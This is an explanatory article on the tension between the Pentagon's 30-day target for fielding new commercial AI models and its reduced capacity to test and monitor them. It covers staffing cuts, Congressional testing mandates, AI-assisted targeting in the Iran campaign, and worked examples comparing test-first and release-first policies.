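The Pentagon, which also calls itself the Department of War, wants troops to have the latest commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release. An AI strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on 9 January 2026 requires the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to arrange this (Department of War, 2026). The target doesn't cover a detector that a contractor retrains for one unit, but the reasoning behind it applies to every AI program. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

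Critics fear that the Pentagon will field systems faster than anyone can find their faults. The dispute is about how much evidence a system's owner needs before troops start using it, and almost nobody involved wants to abolish testing.

### What the orders say

Hegseth's strategy lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to rapid fielding, along with contracting, hiring and security approvals. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that doesn't come from law, so it can't waive the legal duty to test major weapons in realistic conditions. But the Pentagon's manual on testing AI is department policy, so the board could apparently waive a program's monitoring plan or its retest criteria. The strategy doesn't require the board to publish its waivers.

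Hegseth wants to replace long trials with "continuous field experimentation", in which operators try new tools, developers hear back within days, and updates arrive faster than the enemy can adapt. The Pentagon will decide which tools to keep funding mainly by how much people use them and how much they help the mission. Usage is a weak measure of quality, because an analyst who accepts every box the vehicle finder draws uses it more than one who checks them. Mission impact is a better measure, but the strategy leaves the AI office to work out how to measure it.

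The White House memorandum of June 2026 also calls for rapid adoption, but makes "assurance" one of its four pillars. Agencies must ensure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and must test and evaluate it. The memorandum's definition of robustness includes maintaining performance outside the intended operating conditions, and its definition of controllability includes being able to monitor and correct a system. Read strictly, the memorandum would require the owner of the vehicle finder to test it in snow even if the declared envelope covers only summer.

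In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) object that the memorandum makes no office responsible for assurance, provides no money for it, and orders new models to be deployed within a month. The last point is wrong, because the 30-day target comes from Hegseth's strategy, while the memorandum gives agencies 120 days to update their buying procedures for "rapid onboarding". They are partly right about responsibility, because the memorandum doesn't say who will test each system, although it has the director of the National Security Agency and the Director of National Intelligence help produce standard test methods and a joint assurance strategy. It also calls for an AI test range, if Congress funds one.

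The Pentagon launched Agent Network, its project for AI-assisted battle management, in the same month. Its agents scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders within seconds. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents don't select or strike targets on their own, and the project will undergo "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding. The announcement doesn't name the testers or the standard the agents must meet. The manual's detailed procedures don't yet cover generative AI, so outsiders can't infer the standard from them either.

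Agent Network is one of many such projects. An intelligence security official from outside the program told Defense One that numerous Pentagon offices are starting to deploy agents (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, 2026). The official was enthusiastic, but said that tracking how every agent is performing is a major challenge and that governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

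### The argument for speed

Delaying a release for testing can do harm, even if no test report records it. Suppose a new version of the vehicle finder would detect 30 more trucks under nets each week. A six-week test would leave 180 trucks unreported, and some of them may carry weapons that kill soldiers. An inquiry might blame whoever released an untested version that failed, but nobody is likely to investigate the trucks missed during the wait. Hegseth made the general argument in a November 2025 speech, which Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) quotes: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

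Old models can also be dangerous. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said in a talk that without regular updates in a conflict, AI will "go stale", the adversary will corrupt it, and it will be worse than no AI (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*). Updates may have to arrive within hours or days.

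How quickly a model becomes outdated depends on its task. A battlefield model is closer to a malware detector than to a model that ranks hospital patients, because opponents keep adapting. Long tests also use up much of a commercial model's useful life. If a vendor replaces its model every 12 weeks, a six-week test leaves troops only six weeks with the tested version.

Advocates of speed also argue that real use reveals problems that trials miss. Vincent (2026) reports in *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* that technical experts working beside US Transportation Command's operators built dozens of prototype apps during the war with Iran. A developer in the same room can see within minutes that an app leaves out something the operator needs.

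A case described by Josh Wallin, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, supports both sides. A dogfighting program from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, easily beat a human pilot in simulation. When DARPA put it in a real aircraft with test pilots aboard, they kept switching it off, often because of the same novel behaviour that had excited people in the simulator. The problem became clear only in real flight, but those flights were themselves tests, with a pilot aboard who could take control and land. The case shows that testers need realistic conditions, but not necessarily combat.

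The remaining premise is that some testing duplicated other work. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in the office that oversees operational testing. Some overlap is plausible, since each service has its own operational test agency. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, also found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. But lawmakers complained in an August letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026) that the Pentagon had given them no analysis to justify the decision.

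Even if all these premises are true, cutting tests saves time only when tests cause the delay. Grok and ChatGPT joined the Pentagon's AI portal on 31 August 2026, almost eight months after Hegseth set the 30-day target. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) calls the step "long-anticipated". Contracts or security approvals may have caused most of that wait. In the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, called access to such systems "long overdue". Her view of access is compatible with wanting a thorough test first.

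### The argument for testing first

A faulty model can do more damage than a careless analyst because every copy has the same fault. If a retrained detector running on 200 drones has learned to mistake school buses for military trucks, all 200 will make that error on the same morning, while an analyst would make it once. Testing before release gives the owner a chance to find such a fault when the only loss is some staff time.

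Failures also reduce trust, which may be slow to return. Kane and Chaudhry argue that rushing evaluation is self-defeating, because operators learn not to trust a model whose faults nobody has identified, and then stop using it. They also fear the opposite, that operators will defer too readily to fluent recommendations with precise coordinates. Both problems are plausible, and a test with ordinary crews could reveal either. Kane and Chaudhry's figures for how often models make up answers are weaker support, because they come from a 2025 benchmark of models that vendors have since replaced.

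Monitoring needs a baseline, which is the most important point for anyone hoping it can replace testing. Suppose the Pentagon fields the vehicle finder untested, and an analyst finds errors on 14 per cent of the first month's images. The owner can't tell whether the error rate has risen from 10 per cent or was 14 per cent from the start.

The owner could use the first month as the baseline, but any fault present from the start would then count as normal. With 400 labelled images a week, the three-standard-error alarm limit would be about 19 per cent, rather than the 14.5 per cent that would follow from a 10 per cent error rate in a sound test. Labelling the first month's images also amounts to a test, but one carried out while the unit already depends on the detector.

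Advocates of speed can answer that crews will report problems quickly. This is true of crashes and false detections, but much less true of trucks the system fails to detect.

### A thousand targets in a day

The 2026 campaign against Iran shows how much the US military already relies on AI. According to Kane and Chaudhry, Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through the Maven targeting platform, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, more than double the pace of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes over 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Kane and Chaudhry also cite the book *Project Maven* for a later rate of 5,000 targets in a single day.

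A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. People could still have checked each one. At ten minutes per target, the work would take about 167 hours, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. Checking 5,000 targets would take more than 100 people. But if 1 per cent of the recommendations were wrong and nobody caught them, there would be 10 bad targets a day at 1,000 recommendations and 50 at 5,000.

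Nobody outside the government can replace that invented 1 per cent with a measured figure. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a test report, an error rate or any monitoring results for Claude's work in the campaign. The accuracy figures for Maven that journalists reported in 2024 are for older image-recognition models, not Claude. Strike counts measure how much the system did, and would be much the same whether its recommendations were excellent or mediocre. The Pentagon may have tested the system thoroughly in secret, but the public evidence from the campaign doesn't yet show whether fast fielding worked.

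The number of models to test has also grown. On 1 May, after a dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon increased the number of frontier AI vendors on its most highly classified networks from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry. If each of the eight released four new versions a year, testers would have a new one to test about every 11 days.

### Fewer testers

The Pentagon cut its most independent group of testers shortly before this expansion. On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink to 30 civilian posts and 15 assigned military staff, and to end contractor support within a week. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the number of authorised civilian posts before and after the order:

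| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Whole office | 126 | 30 | 45 |

The total for May 2025 includes 37 posts outside the listed areas, probably in two directorates that the office closed. According to Military Times, one of these directorates handled policy and emerging technologies, so the cut may have removed much of the office's expertise in AI. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that only 106 of the 126 posts were filled, so the office lost fewer people than posts.

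The office also oversees fewer programs. Its list had between 237 and 266 programs in each fiscal year from 2021 to 2024, then fell from 265 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programs had finished testing, merged or ended, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. The number of posts fell by a larger proportion, so the number of programs per post rose from about 2.1 (265 programs and 126 posts) to about 3.8 (173 programs and 45 posts). This comparison is crude because the posts include administrators and leave out military staff, but it is consistent with what the office's staff told GAO. They said they now had more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both, and mentioned electronic warfare as a particular gap.

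A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months, and staff lost some of the secure rooms they need for classified work. GAO concluded that the cuts increase the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls, but it found no case in which they had caused this. Some of its evidence comes from staff whose own office had shrunk, although the counts of posts and programs don't depend on their opinions.

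The Pentagon gave GAO only technical comments in reply, and it didn't immediately answer questions from Breaking Defense. The test office is analysing its staffing and workload, and its director told GAO that he was trying to restore more senior supervisory posts. Congress had asked for a report on how the reorganisation affected testing, due within 60 days of a 2026 spending law, but the office hadn't submitted it by May.

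Programs on fast acquisition routes get even less of the office's attention. One such route, the middle tier of acquisition, lets a program build and field prototypes without many of the usual steps. In February 2026 the test office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 such efforts, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. The office's staff worry that the services could use this route to avoid tests the law requires of larger programs. A service's own test agency can still examine a product like the vehicle finder, but it answers to the service that wants to field the product.

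The Pentagon's central staff for responsible AI is smaller still. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit from October 2026, explains that one division of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office was responsible for building trust through testing and monitoring while also streamlining rules. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that only three of the division's 10 authorised posts were filled in February, when the Pentagon counted 378 uses of AI. The armed services and defence agencies do most of the practical work, but three people could hardly have helped every program that needed advice.

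GAO made the modest recommendations that the AI office address its staffing needs and define the roles, responsibilities and meeting schedule of the forum where officials discuss responsible AI. The 2026 strategy has also changed the meaning of "responsible AI", which under earlier policy covered the trustworthiness of a system from design through use. In his section on it, Hegseth emphasises "objectively truthful" answers and freedom from vendors' limits on lawful military use. A detector can meet both conditions even if it misses most of the trucks in a forest.

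### What Congress has ordered

Congress has told the Pentagon to build the common test framework that the strategy lacks. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), part of the annual defence act that became law in December 2025, creates a team under the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer to write it. The framework has to include performance standards, test procedures, documentation rules and time periods for validating models. The section sets four deadlines:

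| Deadline | Duty | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Set up the team | Apparently no public confirmation |
| 1 January 2027 | Name lead organisations for different uses of AI | Not yet due |
| 1 June 2027 | Finish the framework | Not yet due |
| 1 January 2028 | Assess all major AI systems | Not yet due |

The Pentagon has to brief the defence committees within 30 days of completing each step, but it doesn't have to tell the public, so the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that it missed the June deadline. Even if it meets all four deadlines, the 30-day target for new models will have been in force for almost 17 months before anyone finishes the framework for judging them.

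The law also leaves gaps. The compulsory assessment covers only "major" systems, which must have at least 500 users a year, among other conditions. If only 200 analysts used the vehicle finder, it would be exempt, even though its errors could contribute to an air strike. The section sets one deadline for assessing major systems and no explicit schedule for reassessing them. If the Pentagon replaces its models as quickly as Hegseth wants, some of the versions it assesses in 2027 will have been replaced by the end of that year. The required time periods for validating models could solve this if the team makes them short enough.

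Other parts of the act protect the testers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the Pentagon can't eliminate certain cyber teams that support operational tests without first giving Congress a specified certification. Another section, cited in the letter from Senator Warren's office, requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the test director to do the job. The act also creates a steering committee of senior officials, which, according to the Institute for Law & AI, will make policy on evaluating advanced AI.

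Yet Congress also wants speed. The same act established an alternative route for testing new capabilities, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary*. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) found that lawmakers working on the next year's bill worried that the Pentagon hadn't used the flexible powers it already had. A House Armed Services subcommittee draft of that bill included a framework for deploying AI models rapidly.

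The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the fiscal 2027 bill, which was not yet law, on 8 December. Three of its sections bear directly on the dispute (U.S. House of Representatives, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). Section 212 concerns deputy directors for the operational test office and the availability of its annual reports. Section 217 covers regional test hubs and a repository for test data, and section 218 amends the alternative test route.

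The first two sections address known complaints. GAO had asked whether the office's deputies needed senior rank and whether the Pentagon needed its own store of test data instead of one that a contractor manages. Lawmakers had protested in their letter that all of the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July. Those reports were one of the few ways for outsiders to learn which fielded weapons had performed badly in tests.

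### Can continuous testing satisfy both sides?

The two sides partly agree. Kane and Chaudhry think the Pentagon was right to remove many barriers to AI and that the change was long overdue. Shanahan, who wants updates within days, also warns that rushing systems into the field to beat China is risky, because some won't work as intended and the adversary will try to counter them. In December 2025 GAO recommended that the Pentagon involve testers earlier, test in repeated rounds and keep asking users for their views. The Pentagon accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and part of five others. By the following August it had not addressed any of the 13, according to the lawmakers' letter.

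One compromise is continuous testing, with a short test before a staged release and close monitoring afterwards. Whether this is better than a long test depends heavily on how soon someone notices a fault.

Suppose a good update to the vehicle finder helps crews find 30 more trucks a week, but one update in five is faulty and makes them miss 100 more a week until somebody withdraws it. A full test takes six weeks and catches every fault, while a short test takes one week and catches four faults in five. The table gives the average number of trucks gained or lost per update, compared with running the full test.

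| Policy | Crews notice a fault after eight weeks | Crews notice a fault after one week |
|---|---|---|
| Release at once | −16 | +124 |
| One-week test, then release | +88 | +116 |

For example, immediate release gains 180 trucks in four cases out of five, which contributes 144 to the average. In the remaining case, a fault that lasts eight weeks loses 800 trucks, which subtracts 160, so the net result is an average loss of 16 trucks. Immediate release does slightly better than the short test when crews notice faults within a week, but worse than even the six-week test when they take eight weeks. These numbers are invented, but they show that the argument for speed depends on how well the system is monitored after release. If an owner cuts both testing and monitoring, the main justification for cutting either no longer holds.

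The table also treats every error as a missed truck, which is reasonable for a system that advises an analyst but not for an armed drone that might attack buses. Wallin, who is concerned about "getting bogged down in process", says testers should treat software for personnel records very differently from a weapon, and worries that the Pentagon will lump them together. The distinction is sensible because a 30-day limit could suit personnel software but be reckless for a weapon.

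Testers can also do much of the work before the vendor delivers a new model. They can collect and label mission images, set the pass marks and record how the current version performs. A computer can then run thousands of stored cases on the new version in a day, which leaves most of the 30 days for trials with real crews. Thirty days may still be too short for agents that work over several days, or for a unit that has to change how it operates.

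Shanahan suggests putting qualified testers in combat units, since a central facility can't check every update "in the heat of war". A tester in the unit sees the terrain and the latest camouflage, and can start work on the day an update arrives. But that tester shares the unit's deadlines and answers to a commander who may badly want the new version. The arrangement would be safer if an independent office trained the testers, held back some of the test images and regularly rechecked a sample of their results. The Pentagon would then need more people in such an office, and it cut a similar one in 2025.
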